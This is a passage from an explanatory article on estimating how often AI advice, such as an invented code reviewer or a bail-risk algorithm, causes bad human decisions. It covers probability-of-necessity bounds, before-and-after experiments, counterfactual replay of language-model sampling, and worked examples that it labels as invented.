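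Splitting the cases more finely gives a stricter test. Suppose that on 50 of the 850 right-advice changes, the reviewer gave an obviously mistaken reason for its recommendation. Engineers made 20 bad decisions on these 50 changes with the advice and 10 without it. Right advice must then have caused at least 10 bad decisions, so the first assumption is false, and the lower bound on PN rises to 55/120, or about 46%.

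The same split improves the bound for ordinary work, where engineers choose when to consult the reviewer. To apply it, the team has to run the reviewer silently on the changes nobody consulted it about. In the earlier field log, 100 of every 1,000 changes went badly after a consultation and 80 without one. Suppose the reviewer was wrong on 75 of the 100 and would have been wrong on 10 of the 80. That makes 85 bad decisions on changes where its advice was or would have been wrong. The trial indicates there would have been 45 on such changes if nobody had used the reviewer. The advice therefore caused at least 40 bad decisions, which raises the lower bound on PN from 30% to 40%. If right advice never misleads, PN is also at most 75%.

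### Advice that limits the choice

One kind of AI advice guarantees half of conditional monotonicity by design. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that require a person to choose from a short list of possible answers, called a *prediction set*. If the correct answer isn't on the list, the person can't choose it, so a wrong list never leads someone to a correct answer they would have missed without it.

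A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1. The person is shown a list containing the highest-scoring label and every other label that scores at least 1 − λ, where the designer sets λ. At λ = 0, the list has one label, so the classifier in effect decides. At λ = 1, it has every label, so the person is unaided. People must choose from the list so that they don't need to judge when to trust the system. Earlier work had found that this approach can produce complementarity.

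The restriction can also do harm, because it may prevent a person from giving a right answer they would have found alone. Straitouri and colleagues count a case as harmed if the person would be right alone and wrong with the list, so their average harm is PNS. For a single case, they start from a correct unaided answer and ask how likely the person would be to answer wrongly with the list, which is a version of PS. They contrast this with the definition by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, who start from an answer given with the system and ask whether the person would have done better alone, which is closer to PN. Straitouri and colleagues prefer their own version because it lets a designer estimate the harm before deploying the system.

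To do so, they need an assumption about lists that contain the right answer. Under *counterfactual monotonicity*, if a person would succeed with a long list, the same person would also succeed with a shorter one that still contains the right answer, with everything else unchanged. Applied to the full list of labels, this means that a right list never misleads. Harm then occurs only when the list omits an answer that the person would have found:

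harm = P(person right alone, correct answer not on the list)

Anyone with a record of people's unaided answers can calculate this by running the classifier on the same items. But no experiment can confirm the assumption, because the assumption is about two outcomes for one person on one occasion, and only one of them can be observed.

A weaker assumption, *interventional monotonicity*, requires only that for each item, people are at least as likely to succeed with the shorter list. A short list may now mislead some people, provided that it helps at least as many others. (It is a relative of stochastic monotonicity, which also concerns chances and not individual results.) Harm then has a lower and an upper bound:

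P(right alone, answer not on list) ≤ harm ≤ P(right alone, answer not on list) + P(wrong alone, answer on list)

The lower bound holds without any assumption, since everyone fails when the answer is missing from the list. The upper bound adds the people who might be harmed when the answer is on the list. There can't be more of them than people who fail with such a list, and by assumption no more people fail with it than would fail alone.

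Straitouri and colleagues turn this into a method for limiting harm. The designer names the largest acceptable average harm, α, and collects a calibration set of items that people have answered unaided. Under counterfactual monotonicity, longer lists always do less harm, so the method picks the smallest λ that satisfies

(number of calibration cases harmed + 1) / (number of calibration cases + 1) ≤ α

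For instance, with 99 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the method picks the smallest λ whose lists would have harmed at most four of the 99. Under the weaker assumption, it controls the upper bound instead. As lists grow, the first term of that bound falls and the second rises, so the designer has to divide α between them and may find no λ that keeps both terms within their shares.

Straitouri and colleagues tried the method on two sets of data. The first contains 32,431 answers from 145 people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. Nobody in this set used a list, so the researchers estimated accuracy with lists from five classifiers, using a statistical model of how people choose. On the most distorted images they used, the classifiers alone were right 69% to 85% of the time, and people alone were right 77% of the time. The second set contains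 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who did use lists, built with one of the five classifiers, so the researchers could measure accuracy with those lists directly.

If counterfactual monotonicity holds, every system that restricted people's choices did some harm. There was also a trade-off between accuracy and avoiding harm. The λ that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm, so a designer who wanted to stay within that limit had to accept more errors overall. This trade-off nearly vanished on less distorted images, where people alone were right 86% or 90% of the time. The results from people who actually used lists followed the same pattern as the modelled results.

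Straitouri and colleagues also checked interventional monotonicity on the second data set. They grouped images by correct label and difficulty, and people by skill, and found that shorter lists containing the right answer produced higher accuracy unless the task was very easy. This supports the assumption but doesn't fully test it, because the assumption concerns each image and they had too few answers per image to check images individually.

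They admit that the two bounds are often far apart. For one classifier, the upper bound on harm was about 23% at every value of λ, even λ = 1, where the list contains every label and can't harm anybody. The bound is 23% there because people working alone got about 23% of the images wrong. A designer who doubts counterfactual monotonicity therefore learns little beyond the lower bound about how much harm the system does. The method also treats all errors as equally serious, and the evidence comes from one collection of images.

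Prediction sets are less useful for the software team than for sorting photographs. The only options are "release" and "hold", so a set with one option leaves the engineer no choice, and a set with both gives no advice.

### Cash bail in Wisconsin

The bail trial, held in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows what splitting does to real data. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to require *cash bail*, a deposit that the person must pay to be released, or a *signature bond*, which needs no deposit. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses nine factors covering criminal history and age to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with other information, such as the county's resources, to recommend cash bail or a signature bond. Each hearing was randomly assigned to have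 the judge see the assessment or not.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from interim data, which cover about 40% of those enrolled. Showing the judge the assessment increased agreement with its recommendation by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). But it didn't significantly change how often the judge's decision was wrong, whether by requiring bail from someone who would have caused no trouble or by releasing someone who went on to offend. Both the algorithm alone and Llama 3 would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. They also found that a judge should see the assessment only when its scores for missing court and for new crime are relatively high and it also flags a risk of violent crime. They estimated that even this policy would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point.

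Ben-Michael and colleagues don't calculate PN, but their comparison of decisions and recommendations includes the counts needed for the new calculation below. Let Y = 1 if the judge required cash bail, whether or not that decision was right. The calculation concerns only whether the judge would have required cash bail without seeing the algorithm's recommendation.

| | Recommendation shown: cases | Recommendation shown: cash bail | Not shown: cases | Not shown: cash bail |
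| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm recommended cash bail | 335 | 173 (52%) | 344 | 149 (43%) |
| Algorithm recommended a signature bond | 613 | 70 (11%) | 599 | 89 (15%) |
| All | 948 | 243 (25.6%) | 943 | 238 (25.2%) |

Overall, the judge required cash bail almost equally often with and without the recommendation. The lower bound on PN from the bottom row is (25.6 − 25.2) / 25.6, or about 1.5% using the unrounded rates. Someone who saw only this row might conclude that the algorithm had hardly any influence.

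In the first row, the judge saw 335 recommendations of cash bail and required it in 173 of those cases. At the 43% rate without the recommendation, the judge would have required it in about 145, so showing the recommendation caused at least 28 of the cash-bail decisions. In the second row, the judge required cash bail less often when the recommendation was visible, so that row adds nothing to the lower bound, which is 28 out of 243, or about 11.5%. The overall rate barely changed because recommendations of a signature bond prevented about 21 cash-bail decisions on balance.

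If a recommendation never pushes a judge towards the opposite decision, PN is exactly 11.5%. If the only assumption is that recommending a signature bond never leads to cash bail, PN is between 11.5% and 71%. Without either assumption, PN could be as high as 100%.

The sampling error is large. The delta method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 21% for the split bound, and one from well below zero to about 17% for the unsplit figure of 1.5%. The split bound is probably above zero, but its exact size is too uncertain to rely on.

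The judge also handled both cases where the algorithm's assessment was shown and cases where it was hidden, and after seeing enough assessments might have learned to predict the hidden ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that earlier cases don't influence later ones, and used only first arrests to make this assumption more credible. If the judge did learn from the assessments, decisions made without them would look more like decisions made with them, and the comparison would understate the algorithm's influence.

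This split is by what the recommendation was, not by whether it was right. Splitting by correctness would require knowing how everyone would have behaved if released, which is unobserved for anyone who had to post cash bail (the selective labels problem). The recommendation is always available, and splitting by it reveals influence in both directions, but only a split that uses outcomes can show whether that influence was harmful.

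### Splitting by other features

A team can split by anything it knows about a case before showing the advice, such as the type of code, the engineer's experience or the reviewer's stated confidence. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the sharp bounds for any set of such features. He writes about tests of websites and job-training programmes, in which a change may help as many people as it harms and so have no average effect. In the notation used here, with r₁(z) and r₀(z) for the rates of bad decisions among cases with features z, his bounds on the share of cases harmed are

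average of max{0, r₁(z) − r₀(z)} ≤ PNS ≤ average of min{r₁(z), 1 − r₀(z)}

Dividing both ends of the range by r₁ gives bounds on PN in a trial. A finer split can't widen the range, because harm in one group no longer cancels out benefit in another.

To lower the upper bound, we need a group in which people usually fail even without advice. Suppose 30 of the 150 wrong-advice changes contain rare timing faults, and engineers make bad decisions on 28 of the 30 with the advice and 27 without it. Only three of those changes would have gone well without the advice, so the advice can have caused at most three of the 28 failures. That lowers the upper bound on PN from 100% to 95/120, or about 79%. Together with the split that isolated mistaken reasons, this gives a range of 46% to 79% without assuming monotonicity.

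Kallus also proves that features narrow the range to an exact value only when, for almost every combination of features, the outcome is certain either with the advice or without it. For example, if the team could predict perfectly which changes its engineers would get wrong unaided, it could directly count the bad decisions that the advice caused. Ordinary descriptions of a code change predict this much less well, so some range will remain.

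One way to misuse a finer split is to split by something the advice can change, such as how long the engineer spent on the review or whether they followed the recommendation. Engineers who spend an hour on a change after reading a warning aren't comparable to engineers who spend an hour on one without a warning, so engineers in the same group are no longer alike across the two halves of the trial.

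The other is to make the groups too small. Suppose the advice has no effect on anyone, engineers make bad decisions on 12% of changes with or without it, and the team splits the 1,000 changes in each half into 100 groups of ten. By chance, some groups will have more bad decisions with the advice and others fewer, but the formula counts only the groups with more. On average, it would give a lower bound on PN of about 46%, although the true value is zero.

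Deja's remedy works here too. The team uses half of the data to pick the groups that the advice seems to harm and the other half to measure the effect in them. If it picks the wrong groups, the bound will be too low but still valid, because including a group that the advice helps, or leaving out one that it harms, can only reduce the total. Similarly, when the outcome model behind Kallus's estimator is wrong, the estimated range tends to be too wide rather than too narrow. Errors in these directions make the team less likely to blame the tool for harm it didn't cause.

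### Diagrams and partial assumptions

The team may have several features but no data set that contains them all. One trial may have recorded the type of code, and another the engineer's experience. Xie and Li show that their linear programme can still combine the two trials by requiring a single table of hidden shares to match each set of records. The advice must not affect the features. The team can express this condition in a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to those it influences. The rest of the diagram can be incomplete.

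The test used 1,000 randomly generated sets of probabilities for each number of features. With six features available, the average width of the range for PNS was 0.40 using none of them, about 0.325 using only the best one, and 0.32 using all six. Most of the narrowing comes from one informative feature, and for an AI advisor, whether the advice was right is an obvious candidate.

Xie and Li can also use a *mediator*, a variable through which the advice has its effect. For example, the software team might record whether the engineer ran extra tests after reading the advice. Splitting the cases by this variable would be a mistake, but the programme can still use it because the diagram places it after the advice. In their simulations with one background feature and one mediator, the average width of the range was 0.283 with neither, 0.242 with the feature alone and 0.231 with both. However,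 the extra information makes the constraints nonlinear, so a solver may stop before reaching the true extreme and report a range that is too narrow.

The same calculation can allow assumptions about people's behaviour to fail in a limited share of cases. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian, 2026) does this for monotonicity, letting the analyst set the largest share of cases in which it may fail. Mueller and Pearl had earlier limited how often a treatment does harm. Hashimoto and colleagues extend this idea to treatments with several levels and outcomes with several grades, and allow many such limits at once. With data on 649 Portuguese students, for example, they consider the assumption that 99.5% of students would do at least as well by studying more than ten hours a week as by studying five to ten.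 The software team could similarly compare no advice, a verdict alone and a verdict with reasons, and grade decisions by the seriousness of the fault.

If the assumptions contradict the data, the linear programme has no solution, and Hashimoto and colleagues say that the researcher should then withdraw or revise them. Suppose the team assumes that the reviewer prevents at most 60 bad decisions per 1,000. The unsplit trial is compatible with this, since the reviewer could prevent 60 and cause 30, but the split trial contradicts it, because right advice alone prevented at least 75. A limit that fits the data may still be false, so the analyst should report how the range changes with the limit.

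In *Identification and Estimation of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes in Observational Studies*, Shingaki and Kuroki seek exact probabilities without assuming monotonicity. They use a feature with at least four values, each with a different mixture of the four kinds of case. If the team knows the trial rates and the field results for each value, it has enough equations to solve for the share of each kind. The method fails if engineers consult the AI at random, because it relies on them consulting it more often for some kinds of case than for others.

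It also requires that, among cases of the same kind, the feature is unrelated to whether the engineer consults the AI. The type of code would probably not qualify. Engineers may consult the AI about payment code because mistakes there are expensive, even on changes they would get right either way. When this condition fails, the equations sometimes have no solution, which shows that some condition has failed. Otherwise, they give a precise PN that may be wrong.

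## Recording what the person would have decided alone

A trial reveals only one of the two potential outcomes of each change, so even a well-chosen split leaves a range for PN. Some researchers try to observe both outcomes by having people decide twice. In the software team, an engineer would read a change and record a decision to release or hold it, then open the AI reviewer's advice and make a final decision. If the first decision is what the engineer would have done without the AI, we know which row of the four-way table each change belongs in. PN is then the share of bad final decisions for which the first decision was good.

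This before-and-after design is standard in research on AI advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a version in which participants made a prediction and rated their confidence in it, read the AI's prediction and explanation, then predicted and rated again. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI. Twenty had people decide before seeing the advice, and four showed the advice from the start (some did both).

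### Why an over-reliance rate is not PN

These experiments seldom report PN. They usually report *over-reliance*, which broadly means following wrong advice, and the two can differ a great deal. Suppose 1,000 before-and-after decisions reproduce the invented table from the split trial:

| First decision | Advice | Changes | Final decision bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | wrong | 105 | 45 |
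| Good | right | 745 | 0 |
| Bad | wrong | 45 | 45 |
| Bad | right | 105 | 30 |
| All | | 1,000 | 120 |

The advice misled engineers on 45 of the 850 changes they had judged correctly at first, a rate of 5.3%. But those 45 are 37.5% of the 120 bad final decisions. The 5.3% is PS, the risk that advice spoils a good decision. The 37.5% is PN, the probability that a bad decision would have been good without the advice, so a vendor responding to an incident should quote it rather than the 5.3%.

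Researchers also calculate over-reliance in other ways. According to Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 experiments used the traditional measure, which counts every case where someone followed wrong advice. Here that is 90 out of 150, or 60%, but it includes 45 engineers who were already wrong. Another ten used a pair of measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers cases where the first decision was right and the advice wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right decision, here 60 out of 105, or 57%.
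- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers cases where the first decision was wrong and the advice right. It is the share in which the person switched, here 75 out of 105, or 71%.

Both leave out cases where the advice agreed with the first decision, because agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. PN has to include them if any good decision turned bad after right advice. The conversion is

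PN = [(1 − RSR) × share of cases with a right first decision and wrong advice + share that began right, had right advice and ended wrong] / share of bad final decisions

With the invented figures, this is (0.43 × 0.105 + 0) / 0.12, or 37.5%. RAIR affects PN only through the denominator. If engineers always accepted correct advice, the 30 bad decisions in the last row would disappear and PN would rise to 50%, even though the advice would mislead no additional engineers.

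### What recent experiments report

In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people each judged 120 sets of symptoms as a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. With an AI trained on equal numbers of each disease, average RSR was 0.58 and average RAIR was 0.55. With an AI trained mostly on dengue cases, RSR was 0.75 and RAIR only 0.12, so people kept more of their right answers but ignored most of the AI's correct advice. Calculating PN from either pair of rates also requires the number of cases behind each rate. The study used cases chosen so that half of each AI's diagnoses were wrong, so a PN calculated from them wouldn't apply to a tool that errs less often.

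In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced players at trivia tournaments. Each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Over 1,440 responses, first answers were right 42.8% of the time and final answers 81.7%. Gor and colleagues report that AI misled teams in 1.7% of 666 cases where they were right at first, and that teams missed available help in 3.9% of 998 cases where they were wrong.

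Those percentages correspond to about 11 misled answers and 39 missed chances. About 264 final answers were wrong, so PN is roughly 11 out of 264, or 4%. These figures are approximate because the two denominators add up to more than the 1,440 responses. The 39 missed chances don't count towards PN, because those teams would have been wrong without the AI too.

In a few situations, the risk was higher than the averages suggest. Eight of the 11 misled answers came from just 62 cases in which neither AI supported the team's right answer. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams missed the right answer in 20 of 31 cases.

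### What can go wrong with the first decision

Gor and colleagues write that recording the first answer isolates the causal effect of the AI. This is true only if the team would have given that answer without the AI, and if only the advice changes it afterwards.

People may not try hard on their first answer. First answers in the tournament earned no points, and in about half of the cases teams had no answer or weren't confident in it. Some teams might have found the right answer if they hadn't expected help. A failure that the AI caused would then look like one that would have happened anyway, so the estimate of PN would be too low.

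Earlier advice can also influence first decisions. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, people using the AI trained mostly on dengue cases named dengue more often as the trials went on, even before they saw its diagnosis. The count can still be right for the latest advice, but it misses harm from using the tool over time.

Committing to a decision probably makes people harder to sway. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries influenced people most when they came before user reviews, and often prompted no revision when they came after. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 answers by 27 people whose first answer differed from the AI's. Those who were more confident in their first answer had lower odds of adopting the AI's (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). If engineers who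 commit first ignore more advice, both good and bad, the advice will cause fewer bad decisions and correct fewer of their own mistakes, both of which lower PN. A live tool usually shows its advice as soon as the engineer opens the change, so PN may be higher in ordinary work than in the experiment.

A second look changes decisions even without advice. In the tournament, when neither the team nor either AI had the right answer at first, the team still ended up right 5.5% of the time. More discussion may have been enough, or a wrong suggestion might have contained a useful clue. Such corrections make the AI seem to prevent more errors than it does. They also remove failures that would have happened either way, which raises PN. If an engineer talks themselves out of a good decision, the mistake is counted as caused by the advice. The bias can also run the other way, because advice may stop an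 engineer from correcting a mistake that a second look alone would have fixed.

### A control group that looks twice

The software team can measure the effect of the second look by adding a control group. Engineers record a first decision on each change, and a coin toss then determines whether they see the advice or review the change again without it. The figures below are invented, with 1,000 changes in each group.

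| First decision | Changes in each group | Bad after seeing the advice | Bad after a second look alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 850 | 45 | 10 |
| Bad | 150 | 75 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | 130 |

Ten good decisions also turned bad in the control group, so the advice may not have caused all 45 of the first-row reversals included in the simple count. It must have caused at least 35 of them, so the lower bound on PN is 35/120, or 29%.

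The table also gives an upper bound on PN. Of the 150 changes that began badly, only 30 would have ended well if the person had taken a second look alone, so the advice can have caused at most 30 of the 75 failures in that row. It can have caused at most 45 in the other row, so PN is at most 75/120, or 62.5%. With only the overall rates of 12% and 13%, PN could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

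This range doesn't require assuming monotonicity or that the first decision is what the engineer would have done alone. It uses the first decision only as a feature for splitting the cases. However, the baseline is a second look without advice, which is a more careful process than most engineers follow.

A third group could see the advice at once, as in ordinary work. If this group's rate of bad decisions differs from 12%, recording a decision first has changed how engineers use the advice, and the range for PN may not apply to the live tool. The team should also ask for first decisions on only a random sample of changes. *Who Goes First?* (2022), which compares showing AI output at once with showing it after a first decision, in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, suggests that AI output may help most when it interrupts people's thinking least.

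### Asking someone else to decide without the AI

Another approach gives the same case to someone without the AI and leaves the assisted person's work unchanged. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) used it in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* to test a tool for courts handling debt claims that the debtor never answered. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review real Los Angeles cases with or without AI recommendations, and collected 204 evaluations from each group. Students with the AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average legal requirement and about 26% faster.

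Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance by counting the cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong, a student with the AI accepted it, and a student without the AI got the answer right. They found a few such cases for most requirements. But the student without the AI is a different person, who might have done better by being more careful or knowing more law. Even trained research assistants working without the AI agreed only 88% of the time on whether a claim met the rules on the date of last payment.

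Differences between people can make harmless advice look harmful. Suppose the AI reviewer has no effect, every engineer makes bad decisions on 15% of changes, and one engineer's errors are unrelated to another's. If the team compares each advised engineer with an unadvised colleague, the colleague will be right in 85% of the cases where the advised engineer was wrong. The team would then estimate the probability of necessity at 85% when it is actually zero. The error is smaller if engineers tend to fail on the same changes.

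Having several people judge each case without the AI gives a better estimate of what the advised engineer would have decided alone. If nine out of ten get it right, the case was probably not too hard for an unaided person. But this is still only a rate for people like the engineer, and doesn't show what that particular engineer would have done.

The comparison reviewers should also work under realistic conditions. The law students had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while court staff average about four minutes. The court had rejected none of 92 sampled requests, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. Using the students as the baseline would blame the AI for some errors that hurried staff would have made anyway.

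### "I would have done it anyway"

Asking the engineer what they would have decided alone is unreliable, because people's accounts of how they use AI are a poor guide to what they do. Raees and Papangelis conclude that subjective measures such as trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice.

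After an incident, the engineer also has a stake in the answer. One who fears blame may say that the AI was decisive, while one who is proud of their independence may say that it made no difference. Such a statement is useful only if people make it much more often when it is true than when it is false. Suppose PN is 37.5%, and engineers say "I would have done it anyway" in 80% of cases where this is true and 60% of cases where it isn't. These figures are invented. Hearing the statement then lowers the probability that the advice caused the failure only to 31%:

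(0.375 × 0.60) / (0.375 × 0.60 + 0.625 × 0.80) = 0.31

A note written before the engineer saw the advice is much better evidence, even if it only says "leaning towards hold".

### Re-running the model

The AI's part in the decision is easier to investigate than the person's. The team can give the model the same input again, correct an error in the input, or try another version of the model. In Amazon's incident with the outdated wiki, engineers could have re-run the tool with an up-to-date page to see whether its advice changed.

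A single re-run can mislead because most language models choose their words partly at random. A model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token a probability, and a random draw selects one. If the new advice differs from the old, the cause may be the corrected input or the random draw. Running the model 100 times on each input shows how much the correction changes the chance of each recommendation, and whether the original mistake was typical or a fluke.

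But the team may want to know what the model would have written *on that occasion*. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, try to work this out by changing the input and keeping the random draws the same. Their sampler gives each token t a random number u(t) from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the largest value of

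log p(t) + u(t)

where p(t) is the model's probability for that token. This selects tokens with exactly the probabilities the model gave them, but it separates the model's part from the luck, so the luck can be replayed. Reusing the random seed isn't always enough, because a replay that starts partway through the text would begin with the wrong draws. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the state of the random-number generator at every step. When they changed a captain's name in a short story and replayed the draws, the new story began exactly like the original but ended differently.

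For a reviewer that writes only "release" or "hold", the method is equivalent to drawing a number between 0 and 100 and writing "release" if it is below the model's percentage for that word. Suppose the model had a 60% chance of recommending release and did so, and correcting the input lowers that chance to 30%. If the stored draw was 41, the corrected advice would have been "hold", because 41 is above 30. If nobody stored the draw, we know only that it was below 60. Half of those numbers are also below 30, so there is a 50% chance that the model would still have recommended release, compared with 30% if we simply re-ran it on the corrected input.

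The 50% depends on an assumption about how tokens are sampled. Chatzi and colleagues point out that different sampling mechanisms can give every token the same probability and still produce different counterfactual text. They choose one with *counterfactual stability*, meaning the original token stays unless its probability falls relative to another token's. With only two options, this is monotonicity again, since an input that makes "release" more likely never turns a "release" into a "hold". They acknowledge that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that common sampling methods which exclude unlikely tokens may not preserve it.

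Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that none of this is necessary. In his view, the model's choice is a matter of chance, so we can't learn from the original output what it would have written in response to a different input. If so, an ordinary re-run is the right method, and the answer in the example is 30%. A re-run also works for commercial models whose sampler outsiders can't inspect. Beckers regards fixed draws as adding a preference for text close to the original, which is useful only for some purposes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) also notes that fixing the draws always raises the probability of the token the model originally chose, here from 30% to 50%. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) includes a setting for how strongly similarity to the original affects the replay.

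If the system used the stored random draw, replaying that draw shows what the system would have done. If the system stored no draw, an analyst can infer likely draws from the text, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does, but should also report the ordinary re-run.

None of these methods replays the same engineer's decision with different advice. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, face a similar problem with an AI agent that configures a mobile network. They can record the model's random draws but not the chance events in the network, so they infer those with a simulator. This cut the average error in predicted data speeds to 0.15, compared with 0.28 for an ordinary re-run. They could check the result because their "real" network was a detailed emulation that they could restart with the same random seed. The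 team can't restart an engineer's decision in this way, so it still needs a trial to estimate how engineers would have responded to the corrected advice.

### What to log

Much of this evidence is impossible to recover later. For each change, the team should record:

- the type of code, the engineer's experience and any other features it may use to split the cases
- on a random sample of changes, the engineer's first decision and confidence before the advice appears
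- whether the engineer saw the advice, when, and whether a coin toss or the engineer's own choice determined this
- the exact input to the AI, including copies of any documents it retrieved, since a wiki page may change the next day
- the model's version and settings, and the state of its random-number generator if the team has access to it
- the full advice as it appeared on the screen, or the saved output if the team hid it
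- the final decision, its time, and any extra tests or conversations with colleagues that came before it
- a case number that links all this to the later verdict on the decision, from an assessor who doesn't know whether the engineer had the advice

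## Decisions that depend partly on chance

An engineer who reviews the same code change on two mornings may release it on one and hold it on the other. A language model that samples its words can also recommend releasing the change on one run and holding it on the next. Tian and Pearl attribute such variation to unknown details of the background situation, such as a person's state of mind, so every case still has a definite answer about what would have happened. They name quantum mechanics as the standard exception. If human decisions are also an exception, then in some cases we can give only the probability of each outcome, because no definite answer exists.

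### One engineer and 100 identical changes

Suppose an engineer reviews 100 changes that are alike in every way that matters. The engineer makes a bad decision on 30% of them when working alone and on 60% when given wrong advice by the AI reviewer. These invented rates match those for wrong advice in the split trial. After one of the 60 bad decisions made with the advice, we want to know the probability that the engineer would have decided well without it.

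If hidden details determine every decision, each change belongs in one row of the four-way table, and PN depends on how many of the 30 failures without the advice are also among the 60 failures with it. PN is 50% if all 30 are and 100% if none are.

Now suppose that the details have no effect on the decision, and each decision is made purely by chance at those rates. The failure then gives no information about what the engineer would have done without the advice. The engineer would still have had a 70% chance of making a good decision, so PN is 70%.

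That last calculation does not use the 60%. PN would still be 70% if the advice had raised the error rate to 90%, or had left it at 30% because the engineer never read it. So when decisions depend partly on luck, a high PN may mean only that a second attempt would probably have gone better. An analyst who reports PN should also report the excess risk ratio, which is 50% for this engineer and zero for advice that has no effect.

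### Mechanisms that stay random

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, develop a general theory of such cases. In their models, a situation u determines only three chances:

- a(u), the chance that the engineer has the advice
- b(u), the chance of a bad decision with it
- c(u), the chance of a bad decision without it

They assume that the situation already contains every other cause of the decision, so whatever variation remains is luck. Within one situation, the outcomes with and without the advice are therefore independent, and

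PN = [average over situations of a(u) × b(u) × (1 − c(u))] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

Tian and Pearl's deterministic model is the special case in which every chance is 0 or 1. They say in a footnote that their definition also works with intrinsic chance, but they derive their bounds for fixed answers.

Watson and Beckers prove that, without further assumptions, allowing for chance doesn't change those bounds. Any mixture of chances divides the cases among the eight shares used earlier, one for each of the four kinds of case with the advice and one for each without it. A deterministic model can produce the same division by having one situation for each share. Models with and without chance therefore allow exactly the same tables, so the trial and field data give the same ranges under both.

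The theories differ once an analyst adds monotonicity. In a given situation, the advice prevents a bad decision with probability (1 − b) × c. Classical monotonicity requires this probability to be zero in every situation, so in each one either the advice guarantees a bad decision (b = 1) or the engineer can't go wrong alone (c = 0). The engineer whose chance of a bad decision is 60% with wrong advice and 30% without it breaks this rule. Wrong advice doubles that engineer's risk on every change, but in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of cases the decision would be good with the advice and bad without it.

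### Stochastic monotonicity

Watson and Beckers propose a weaker condition, *stochastic monotonicity*, which requires only that b(u) is at least c(u) in every situation. Under this condition, an engineer who follows the advice may succeed by chance where they would have failed by chance without it, but the advice never raises the probability of success.

Write PNₘ for the value under classical monotonicity, [P(Y = 1) − r₀] / P(X = 1, Y = 1). The sharp bounds are

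PNₘ ≤ PN ≤ PNₘ + (1 − PNₘ) × P(X = 1, Y = 0) / [P(X = 1, Y = 0) + r₀ − P(X = 0, Y = 1)]

In a randomised trial, the last fraction simplifies to (1 − r₁) / (1 − r₁ + r₀). For the wrong-advice cases, PNₘ is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50, and the upper bound is 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40 / 0.70, or about 0.79.

To see where the 79% comes from, suppose wrong advice always ruins the decision on 30 of 100 changes, where the engineer alone would always succeed. On the other 70, the advice makes no difference, and the engineer fails 3 times in 7 by luck. With the advice, 60 decisions go badly, 30 from each group. Without it, all 30 from the first group and about 17 (4 in 7) of the 30 from the second would have gone well, a total of about 47 out of 60, or 79%.

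The table shows four ways of producing the same two error rates, per 100 changes with wrong advice.

| Kind of case | Classical monotonicity | Pure luck | Upper limit under stochastic monotonicity | Upper limit with no assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad either way | 30 | 18 | 13 | 0 |
| Caused bad decision | 30 | 42 | 47 | 60 |
| Prevented bad decision | 0 | 12 | 17 | 30 |
| Good either way | 40 | 28 | 23 | 10 |
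| PN | 50% | 70% | 79% | 100% |

So PN lies between 50% and 100% with no assumptions and between 50% and 79% under stochastic monotonicity. It is exactly 50% under classical monotonicity and exactly 70% if all the remaining variation among these identical changes is due to luck.

Luck makes more difference to the trial as a whole. Conditional monotonicity gave an exact PN of 37.5%, partly because it implied that right advice caused none of the 30 failures that followed it. If we assume only that right advice never raises the chance of a bad decision, up to 29 of those 30 might have gone well on a fresh attempt. Wrong advice could account for up to 71 of the 90 failures that followed it. PN for the whole trial then lies between 37.5% and 83%. The lower bound is the same as the earlier value, which was exact only on the assumption that every case had a fixed answer.

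Trial and field rates can be checked against stochastic monotonicity only with Tian and Pearl's test for classical monotonicity, r₁ ≥ P(Y = 1) ≥ r₀, so they cannot favor one assumption over the other. The analyst has to choose between them based on knowledge of how people decide. Stochastic monotonicity can also be false, because even wrong advice may improve the odds, as in the example of the forgotten configuration file.

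### Testing how consistent people are

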